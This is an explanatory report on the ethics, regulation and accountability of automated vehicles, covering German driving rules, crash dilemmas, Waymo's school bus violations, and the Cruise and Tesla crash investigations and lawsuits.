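An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry had already ruled out a preference for the young in 2017, when it published 20 rules for automated driving. The first two, which Bonnefon and colleagues quote in their 2019 article, make safety for all road users the main purpose and allow licensing only if automation is expected to cause less harm than human driving. The ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them, which seems to exclude the egoistic setting of the knob, at least against a bystander on the pavement.

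The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows software to reduce their number. It tries to reconcile these positions by considering people's interests before anyone knows who will be in which crash. At that point, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those who later die. This argument supports better brakes, but it does not clearly support moving the car between the cyclist and the lorry closer to the lorry. That move reduces total deaths but raises the risk to passengers, so someone who rides in these cars and never cycles is worse off from the start.

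Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* examines as a possible role model, took effect in July 2021. It requires a system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that puts human life above everything else. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act does not say whether the system may endanger one person to save five, and it leaves out the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people.

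A manufacturer can obey the ban on weighing people differently by leaving age out of its formulas, but that would not make its cars equally safe for everyone. The pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed more children than adults, even though no one had designed them to give children less weight. The Act also has no rule for dividing risk in ordinary driving, although that is when cars most often divide it.

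Legislators still have a better claim to set the limits than owners or manufacturers, because they answer to people who will never buy the car. One workable limit would be that no group of road users may face more risk from automated cars than from human drivers. If human drivers would have killed 20 cyclists and 20 passengers over the billion passes, either lane position would meet this limit. A company could then choose between them if it published its choice and reasons.

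### Do crash dilemmas describe driving?

Many researchers think the attention given to dilemmas has been a mistake. Goodall lists the usual complaints: dilemmas offer only two options with certain outcomes, assume the car has complete information about its surroundings, and hardly ever happen. A real car's software might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. The car can brake, move over a little and give her time to get clear, which the dilemmas don't allow.

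Johannes Himmelreich argues for studying mundane situations instead, such as crosswalks and left turns, where cars constantly trade one person's safety or time against another's. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that real situations are too uncertain and particular to reduce to a sum of lives, and that the puzzle treats the deaths as given even though people could change the streets and vehicles that produce them. Lower speeds, for instance, would prevent many emergencies of the kind the puzzle describes.

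Defenders of such dilemmas reply that rare events will happen once there are millions of automated cars, and that the software will do something in them whether or not anyone has thought about it. Dilemmas are also useful for testing rules. Goodall, despite his criticisms of them, points out that a car programmed to minimise harm will always hit the motorcyclist wearing a helmet if it must hit one of two. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, says dilemmas can also be used to explain why people's judgements conflict, for example when they hold that a car should not swerve even if a bystander should divert the tram.

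The objection is right that cars spend most of their time in ordinary driving, and engineers would learn little about lane position from 13 versions of a brake failure, each with different victims. But the fault in the helmet case would also affect ordinary driving. A planner that minimised expected harm might pass every helmeted cyclist a little more closely, and so penalise people for protecting themselves.

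A 2025 dispute shows how a dilemma can also mislead. The engineer Chris Gerdes has argued that an automated car's duties depend on the duty of care that road users owe one another. His example is a cyclist who treats a stop sign as a yield sign, which is legal in only some American states. According to Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), Gerdes argued that a cyclist who did this illegally would probably breach a duty to the automated car, which could then be justified in hitting the cyclist rather than swerving into another car with five people inside. Streetsblog USA objects that studies have found the manoeuvre reduces crashes.

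Gerdes's conclusion looks reasonable because the car would have to swerve into five people to avoid the cyclist, but that also makes the cyclist's offence almost irrelevant. Few people would want the car to swerve even if the cyclist had the right of way. Testing whether someone who breaks a rule should get less protection would require an example with an empty oncoming lane or a small risk to the car's own passenger. In those cases, it is hard to see why a cyclist should lose a safety margin by crossing into a state where the same riding is illegal.

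### A cyclist and a double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 experts about the kind of case Himmelreich recommends. Twelve of the experts worked in academia and six in industry, in fields including motion planning, law, ethics and psychology. In the scenario, an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in view.

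When asked general questions about planning a manoeuvre, the experts gave 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the environment. In the cyclist scenario, those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that it *should* stay behind. Several said that it should overtake, because following would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and put pressure on the cyclist.

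The experts' answers are not votes on what the car should do, because the questions asked what it would do and only some experts volunteered an opinion on what it should do. The sample was also small, and the researchers suggest including regulators, insurers and urban planners in future work. The experts' reasons are more informative than the numbers, especially because experts on both sides appealed to safety. One thought it safer to stay behind and avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought it safer to overtake and keep traffic moving.

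Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from these answers. The car must always put safety first. It may act pragmatically when strictly obeying the law would compromise comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs tight limits and a good justification.

Overtaking may lower the risk to the cyclist while raising it for someone coming round a bend, so putting safety first does not settle this case. As one of the experts pointed out, a car that accepted no risk would never move. The guidelines also don't specify who decides whether getting a passenger there on time justifies crossing the line. If each company decides for itself, different fleets will treat cyclists differently, and a driver coming the other way will not know which cars might be on the wrong side of the road.

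Lawmakers can make some of these decisions openly. Another expert expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist who is travelling below 10 mph. With an exception like that, the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver know what to expect, and an engineer can write it into the software without having to decide how much risk to one person is justified by saving another person's time.

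## What does the school bus case show about choices that combine?

All 50 states require drivers to stop, regardless of the delay, when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off (Education Week, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars were recorded passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta about 30 times during the 2025–26 school year. Two causes are now public, and each involved choices by several people that had to combine before a car broke the law.

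### A courtesy to buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

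The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to check its own video. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's lower count is weak evidence that the cars behaved better there, because its reports depended on someone happening to see a violation.

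Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

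Both choices were reasonable by themselves. A car that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board, and engineers have good reasons to keep improving predictions. According to Waymo, the older feature did not cause this behaviour until the August release. Without that feature, the new prediction method would probably have been harmless here, because the car would have had no reason to move. Changing either choice alone would have kept the car where it was, so the violations depended on both, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to one team of engineers.

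The result also depended on how engineers had ranked the software's goals. Waymo's remedy ranked staying stopped for a school bus above giving way to a priority vehicle. If the engineers had written that ranking earlier, a wrong prediction about the bus would not have mattered.

Faults like this are easy to miss in testing. A tester would mainly check whether the new prediction method was more accurate, and might find that it was. The fault appears only when a car is already waiting for a bus and the software wrongly predicts that the bus is about to move. Waymo evidently did not test that situation thoroughly enough before the release, which was another human contribution to the failure.

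### The repair and the school run

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while analysing an increase in its cars passing school buses with their stop arms out. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The 10 December filing covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November.

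On 5 November, Waymo told the school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem, though installation had only just begun. The district then recorded five more violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but not that the fix failed, because some cars still had the old software until 17 November.

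On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and it had some grounds, since every car had received the fix three days earlier. But on 1 December another Waymo passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to a district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Four days later, when Waymo announced the recall, it still considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

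By then the refusal was hard to defend. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day under the district's request, but it had less disruptive options. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suggests keeping cars away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, regardless of its lights. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars during those hours. The following April, one of its cars drove into a flood, and the company that same day restricted where its fleet could go. A software fault endangers children at a bus stop only if someone also decides to keep the cars driving there, so the managers' choice was also a cause of the later violations.

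Nobody locally could overrule them. Since 2017 Texas had barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so the district's main tool was a $300 ticket. By early March 2026 it had issued 25, and Waymo had paid each one on time, according to The Texas Tribune. The total, about $7,500, is too little to influence a company of Waymo's size. NHTSA, the federal regulator, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at the requested times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall, in an email from the head of its defects office (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

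In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for about four hours, including on the buses' different light patterns. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January. The data may still have been useful, since engineers may not yet have used them to update the software. But four hours in a car park could not reproduce a morning pick-up, with children crossing and impatient drivers going round the bus.

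### A one-word answer

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up students on an undivided road in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance staff, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

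The agent was wrong, and the car would presumably have stayed stopped if the answer had been "Yes". But the mistake mattered only because of choices other people had made. The software needed help to recognise flashing lights on a school bus in good weather, and someone had designed a process in which one answer from one agent could let a correctly stopped car drive on. The car's own check on the advice did not prevent the violation, because the software was already unsure what the bus's signals were doing when it asked for help.

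The prompt may have made a mistake more likely, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent unsure about either might answer "No". It is unclear what the agent could see or how long they looked.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting until the bus leaves. Waymo could therefore have required a second agent to agree before a car passed a possible school bus, or made the car wait until the bus drove off. Either rule would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a parked, empty bus, but that seems a minor drawback.

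### A query a year later

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a company's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate, and will now try to establish what caused the incidents.

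The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.6. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so the real numbers could be better or worse than in this example.

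Austin's records suggest a similar improvement. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix, but only about six in the 15 weeks from mid-November to early March. This makes NHTSA's majority harder to explain, since Austin had recorded 19 before the fix. NHTSA must be counting many incidents that Austin's cameras did not record, leaving out many that they did, or both. Its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

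Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If accurate, the lack of citations is fairly good evidence about Austin, where every school bus has cameras, but weaker evidence about other cities, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The earliest event that Waymo traced to its priority fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, reports that Waymo plans to answer NHTSA's questions and has welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating.

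### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for some or all of the violations, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | Cars slow or stop, then drive on. Violations rise with the new release and end with the fix | Waymo's own analysis, and 12 linked citations | Some cars never slowed, and violations continued |
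| Weak perception | Cars miss the signals, especially from awkward angles or with unfamiliar lights | The question on 12 January, and the data collection on light patterns | Some cars stopped for the bus before passing it |
| Human error | A remote agent gives a wrong answer before the car passes | The answer on 12 January | Only one known case |
| Incomplete repair | Violations become rarer after the fix but continue for other reasons | Austin's count, and the violations after 17 November | The total number is secret |

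There is good evidence that the wrong priority led to the 12 citations Waymo linked to it. Waymo had access to the cars' logs, and admitting that a software update had introduced a fault was not in its interest. But the district had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven either had another cause or were missed in Waymo's analysis. Koopman also argues that the explanation does not match the videos. It concerns when a stopped car moves off again, but many of the videos show cars passing a bus without visibly stopping or slowing.

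Weak perception could explain those cases. Waymo gave a similar explanation for the Atlanta incident, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That is plausible for a car approaching from the right, since the stop arm is on the left. It is less plausible for the bus on 1 December, unless the software failed to recognise the bus's lights for almost a minute. The evidence for weak perception is also indirect, because a company might collect data on light patterns either after its cars had missed them or as a precaution.

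Human error only partly explains what happened on 12 January, because the remote agent's answer would not have mattered if the software had been sure of the signals. Agents may also have given wrong answers on other occasions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video of every remote session connected with an incident, and for the criteria that software and staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus. Those records could show whether similar errors happened at other times.

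An incomplete repair best fits the whole sequence, meaning that the November fix removed one cause and left at least one more. This is compatible with the other three explanations. The 12 January incident supports it most clearly. A new ranking of priorities could not have prevented that violation, because the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer. It is still unclear how many of the later incidents came from perception, remote staff or some remaining form of the original fault.

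Koopman also speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning and that such systems struggle with rare situations governed by special rules. Waymo has mentioned only a change in prediction, which could involve a new trained network without replacing the rest of the system. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so an independent account of the causes may not appear before 2028.

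### Do human drivers do any better?

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, defended the cars in January 2026, writing that they safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Waymo's Safety Board had also considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Austin's district has issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, and Waymo accounts for very few of them. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them while the Waymo was waiting for an answer or had just stopped. But human drivers greatly outnumber Waymos, so the totals don't show which drives better.

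Critics have tried to correct for this by counting violations per vehicle. Koopman, assuming a fleet of 200 in Austin, estimates a rate of 12 per cent for Waymos and about 1 per cent for human drivers' cars. Harris (2026), assuming just over 100 Waymos, estimates one violation for every four of them and one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, a 65-fold difference. The estimates differ partly because neither critic knows the exact size of the fleet.

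Both comparisons are unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars work out to roughly 1,000 miles per car a week, while an average American car covers a little over 200. If Austin's fleet is typical, Koopman's 12-fold difference shrinks to about 3-fold per mile, and Harris's to about 14-fold. On these rough figures, the Waymos still did worse than human drivers, although they may also have driven on streets with more school buses.

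The right measure would be illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one, so the company should be able to calculate its own rate. Peña cited "thousands" of encounters a week but gave no number of violations over the same period and no figure for human drivers. His claim could be true, but Waymo has not published the numbers to support it.

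Waymo has also relied on its crash record, telling The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found that their overall crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, though 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures are good reasons to think that the cars are safer in general, but they are poor evidence about school buses because most illegal passes end without a crash, whoever is driving.

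For the same reason, it is only slightly reassuring that no Waymo has hit a child while passing a bus. Even if the true risk were one collision in every nine passes, the chance of no collisions in 25 passes would still be about 5 per cent. Waymo's better argument is that its cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians while passing. That probably makes an illegal pass by a Waymo less dangerous than one by a distracted driver. But the law requires cars to stop because the bus can hide a child who runs out too late for a driver or a sensor to see them in time.

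Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, compares Waymo with the people who received a citation in the first semester. About 98 per cent of them did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting more. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets individual drivers against a whole fleet that shares the same software. But a ticket can make a person more careful the same day, while Waymo's engineers have to find the fault, fix it and install the new software. Unlike a ticket, which goes to one driver, an update can correct every car at once, but only for the faults the engineers have found.

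## Can an outcome be traced to the choice behind it, and what hides the link?

Waymo's engineers could correct the school bus fault only after they worked out which software release introduced it and why. Outsiders know about it mainly because the company explained it in a recall report. Tracing an outcome means showing, with evidence, which human choice contributed to it and how. An investigator needs records of what the car did and why people designed it that way, and a method for testing whether a different choice would have changed the outcome.

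### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and decision logs | What the software detected, predicted and planned | Uber's changing classifications in Tempe |
| Software version | Whether a behaviour began with a particular release | Waymo's release of August 2025 |
| Settings | What the owner or operator had chosen | Whether a Tesla was in Mad Max mode |
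| Remote messages | What the car asked and what a person answered | The wrong "No" about a school bus in Austin |
| Design records | Why engineers chose a rule or a number | Uber's reason for its one-second pause |
| Training and labelling records | Which recordings and labels shaped a network | Whether annotators ignored "No Turn on Red" signs |

Computers can save logs, versions, settings and messages automatically, but design records exist only if people write down their reasons. Investigators could see from the Tempe log that the software had waited a second before braking, but they had to ask Uber why. An engineer who chose a threshold three years ago may have left the company, or may remember the reason as better than it was.

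The clocks in the car and at the remote assistance centre also have to be synchronised. If the centre's clock runs two seconds behind the car's, an answer that arrived after the car moved off can appear to have arrived before the car moved.

### What the recorders keep

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few measurements around a crash. Under the long-standing federal rule, it stores the car's speed, the throttle position and whether the brakes were on, twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 raises this to ten times a second for 20 seconds. These readings can show whether anyone braked. But the recorder stores no video or list of detected objects, and the federal rule does not require it to record whether driver assistance was on. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown a car travelling at a little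 over 40 mph and hardly slowing, but not the faulty predictions.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a separate recorder for automated driving. The recorder logs the time and software version whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. This helps to establish who was driving, which insurers and lawyers often dispute. The regulation does not require the recorder to store what the sensors detected, so the record may show that the car made an emergency stop but not what it stopped for.

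The company usually has the fullest record of a crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a Tesla's computer compiles what Tesla calls a snapshot after a crash. The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, whose system unpacks it into files stored across its servers. Staff can find these files by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. Tesla can use them to make an "augmented" video that shows what the car's software was detecting and planning.

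A car with several cameras produces far more data than anyone could keep, so engineers decide what triggers a recording like this. If the trigger responds only to an impact, it will miss a cyclist who falls because the car passed too close without touching them.

### Running a crash again

A log records the order of events, which is often not enough to show what caused them. To test a causal claim, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back through the software. They first run the software unchanged, to check that the replay reproduces what the car did, and then run it again with one component changed.

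A replay of the Tempe crash could have changed only the rule that discarded an object's history when its classification changed, and left everything else the same, including the one-second pause and the braking limits. If the simulated car had then predicted the woman's path and stopped in time, that would have been strong evidence that the rule contributed to her death. Uber's own replay could not show this because it changed many things at once.

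Changing one component at a time can mislead engineers when a fault comes from two choices combined, as it did in Waymo's school bus fault. Removing either the new prediction method or the older feature for giving way to buses would keep the car still, so engineers who removed only one might blame it alone. They would need to test all four combinations to find that the car drives on only when both are present.

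A replay also becomes less reliable as the simulated car departs from what the real car did. If it brakes two seconds earlier, its cameras would see a different scene from the one recorded, so engineers have to generate the missing images and guess how other people would have reacted. In Tempe, the woman might have noticed the car slowing and hurried, or stopped. Engineers can account for some of this uncertainty by running many versions with slightly different assumptions. If the car crashes in 90 of 100 runs with the original rule and in 15 of 100 with the new one, the rule clearly matters, even though no single run proves it.

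An end-to-end model is harder to test in this way, because it may contain no separate rule to change. Engineers can still replay the same network on the same data and confirm what it did. To test whether certain recordings taught it to do that, they would have to train another network without those recordings, which is expensive. Training also involves chance, so two networks trained on identical data can behave differently. If six of ten networks trained with the suspect recordings crash in the replay, and four of ten trained without them do, the difference could easily be due to chance.

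Some trained networks are easier to examine. The self-play networks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built take their reward weights as an input, so an engineer can replay a crash with a higher weight on collisions without changing the network. Waymo's model produces objects and road features that engineers can inspect, so they can at least check whether it detected a pedestrian.

### When a model gives its reasons

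An explanation that a model generates before choosing a path can be wrong in two ways, even if it seems to make the model's behaviour easier to trace. It may describe one action when the model takes another, as often happened with the models that Wagner and colleagues tested. Or it may describe the right action but give the wrong reason. For example, a vehicle might slow down, as the explanation says, but in response to the brake lights of the car ahead rather than the cyclist the explanation mentions.

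Developers can train models to match their words to their actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37 per cent. Such training doesn't ensure that the stated reason is the real one, because a model could satisfy it by learning to describe whatever it was going to do anyway.

Engineers can test the reason more directly with a replay. If they remove the cyclist from the images and the car slows just as much, the cyclist was probably not the reason. Oh and Lee ran a test of this kind with covered objects, and their models failed it. Investigators should therefore treat an explanation in a car's log as a hypothesis to test.

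### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

In the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, the technical link between a design choice and an injury was fairly clear, but the company did not make it clear to regulators. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. The car dragged the woman, trapped underneath, for 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries.

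Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise's engineers had made the manoeuvre depend on the type of impact, so a wrong classification was enough to trigger it. The software also failed to detect the woman under the car. According to IoT World Today, an investigation commissioned by Cruise found that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. The engineers could have made the car stay still after an impact if a pedestrian had been directly in front of it just beforehand and the software could no longer find them. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to keep them stationary after crashes like this one.

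Cruise met regulators and city officials the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents for the company. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not point it out. In some meetings, a poor connection prevented the video from playing properly. California's DMV maintained that the video it saw ended before the car moved again, according to Luu's summary of the investigation.

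Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in those meetings. This is a limited finding. Bryant Walker Smith, in a comment for Stanford CIS, noted that the firm's clients also included General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that the report contained almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with General Motors. Even if the finding is right, staff who believed that a video was failing to play had an obvious reason to describe the most important thing in it.

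The written record is worse for Cruise. Fortune reports that in its early communications with some regulators, the company disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise mentioned the dragging in the report it sent to NHTSA after 30 days, as Smith points out, but by then the DMV had suspended its driverless permits.

In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and agreed to pay another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These sums were small for a company owned by General Motors, and losing its permits did far more damage. Many of Cruise's leaders left, the company cut about a quarter of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The public was able to read the investigation partly because a judge at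 the utilities commission had ordered Cruise to attach it to its settlement motion, according to a filing by the company.

### The missing snapshot

Crash data from a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, took more than five years to reach the people suing the company. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S using Autopilot, an older Tesla driver-assistance system that he had to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

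Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, for The Washington Post, that the car sent its snapshot to Tesla straight after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice for Teslas. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

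Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and, in 2023, asked for the crash data. Tesla searched its index, found no entry for the car's computer or the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In October 2024, the plaintiffs' experts examined a copy of the computer's memory. A hacker known as greentheonly, who worked with them, found the crash data in it within minutes. The memory also held a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

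The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had wilfully withheld the data. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a member of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the copy on its servers. That would explain why the search failed, but not who did it or why.

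A different Florida judge was harsher in a separate wrongful-death case that October. Electrek reported that he found Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders to hand over data. Electrek later wrongly attributed that sanction to the Key Largo case, which makes the finding against Tesla there look more serious than it was.

### What the data showed

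The plaintiffs used the recovered snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and kept planning a path through the parked Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car detected the stop sign and the edge of the road, but gave no audible alert about these obstacles and never used its emergency brakes.

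Both sides thought the video helped them. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's software had the information it needed to warn McGee and did not use it. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to stop if he had been watching. He accepted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at the car's speed of 62 mph.

The distances suggest that a late warning would have done little. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, and a driver looking for a phone on the floor could easily need 1.5 seconds to look up and brake. Automatic braking could have done more. If the car had braked at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the vehicle, it would have needed about 157 feet to stop. If it had braked only when it detected the pedestrian, it would still have been travelling at about 32 mph when it hit the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also claimed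 that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact, and if that is right, a warning alone could have helped.

But McGee had his foot on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's cruise control, which would have held the car to 45 mph on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was still available after the override, and the plaintiffs' expert had not firmly concluded that it should have activated.

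*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes three design choices that the plaintiffs blamed for the crash. Tesla had not limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, or made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The brief argues that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms.

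The decision not to limit where Autopilot worked is easy to document. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's cars had recorded this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

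It is much harder to show that these choices caused this crash. A replay could test whether different braking software would have stopped the car, but not whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been steering himself. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and that he knew it was his job to watch the road. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he could have had the same crash without Autopilot. There is stronger evidence that Tesla's choices made inattention more common. NHTSA concluded from a wider set of crashes that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention.

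### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the Key Largo crash and McGee 67 per cent. The jurors valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and assigned Tesla about $43 million of that. They also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. The percentages are the jurors' judgement of fault and could not have been calculated from a log or replay, because the crash might not have happened if either Tesla or McGee had acted differently.

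A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the snapshot probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", while Tesla called it irrelevant when asking for a new trial. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and found that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

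Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that August.

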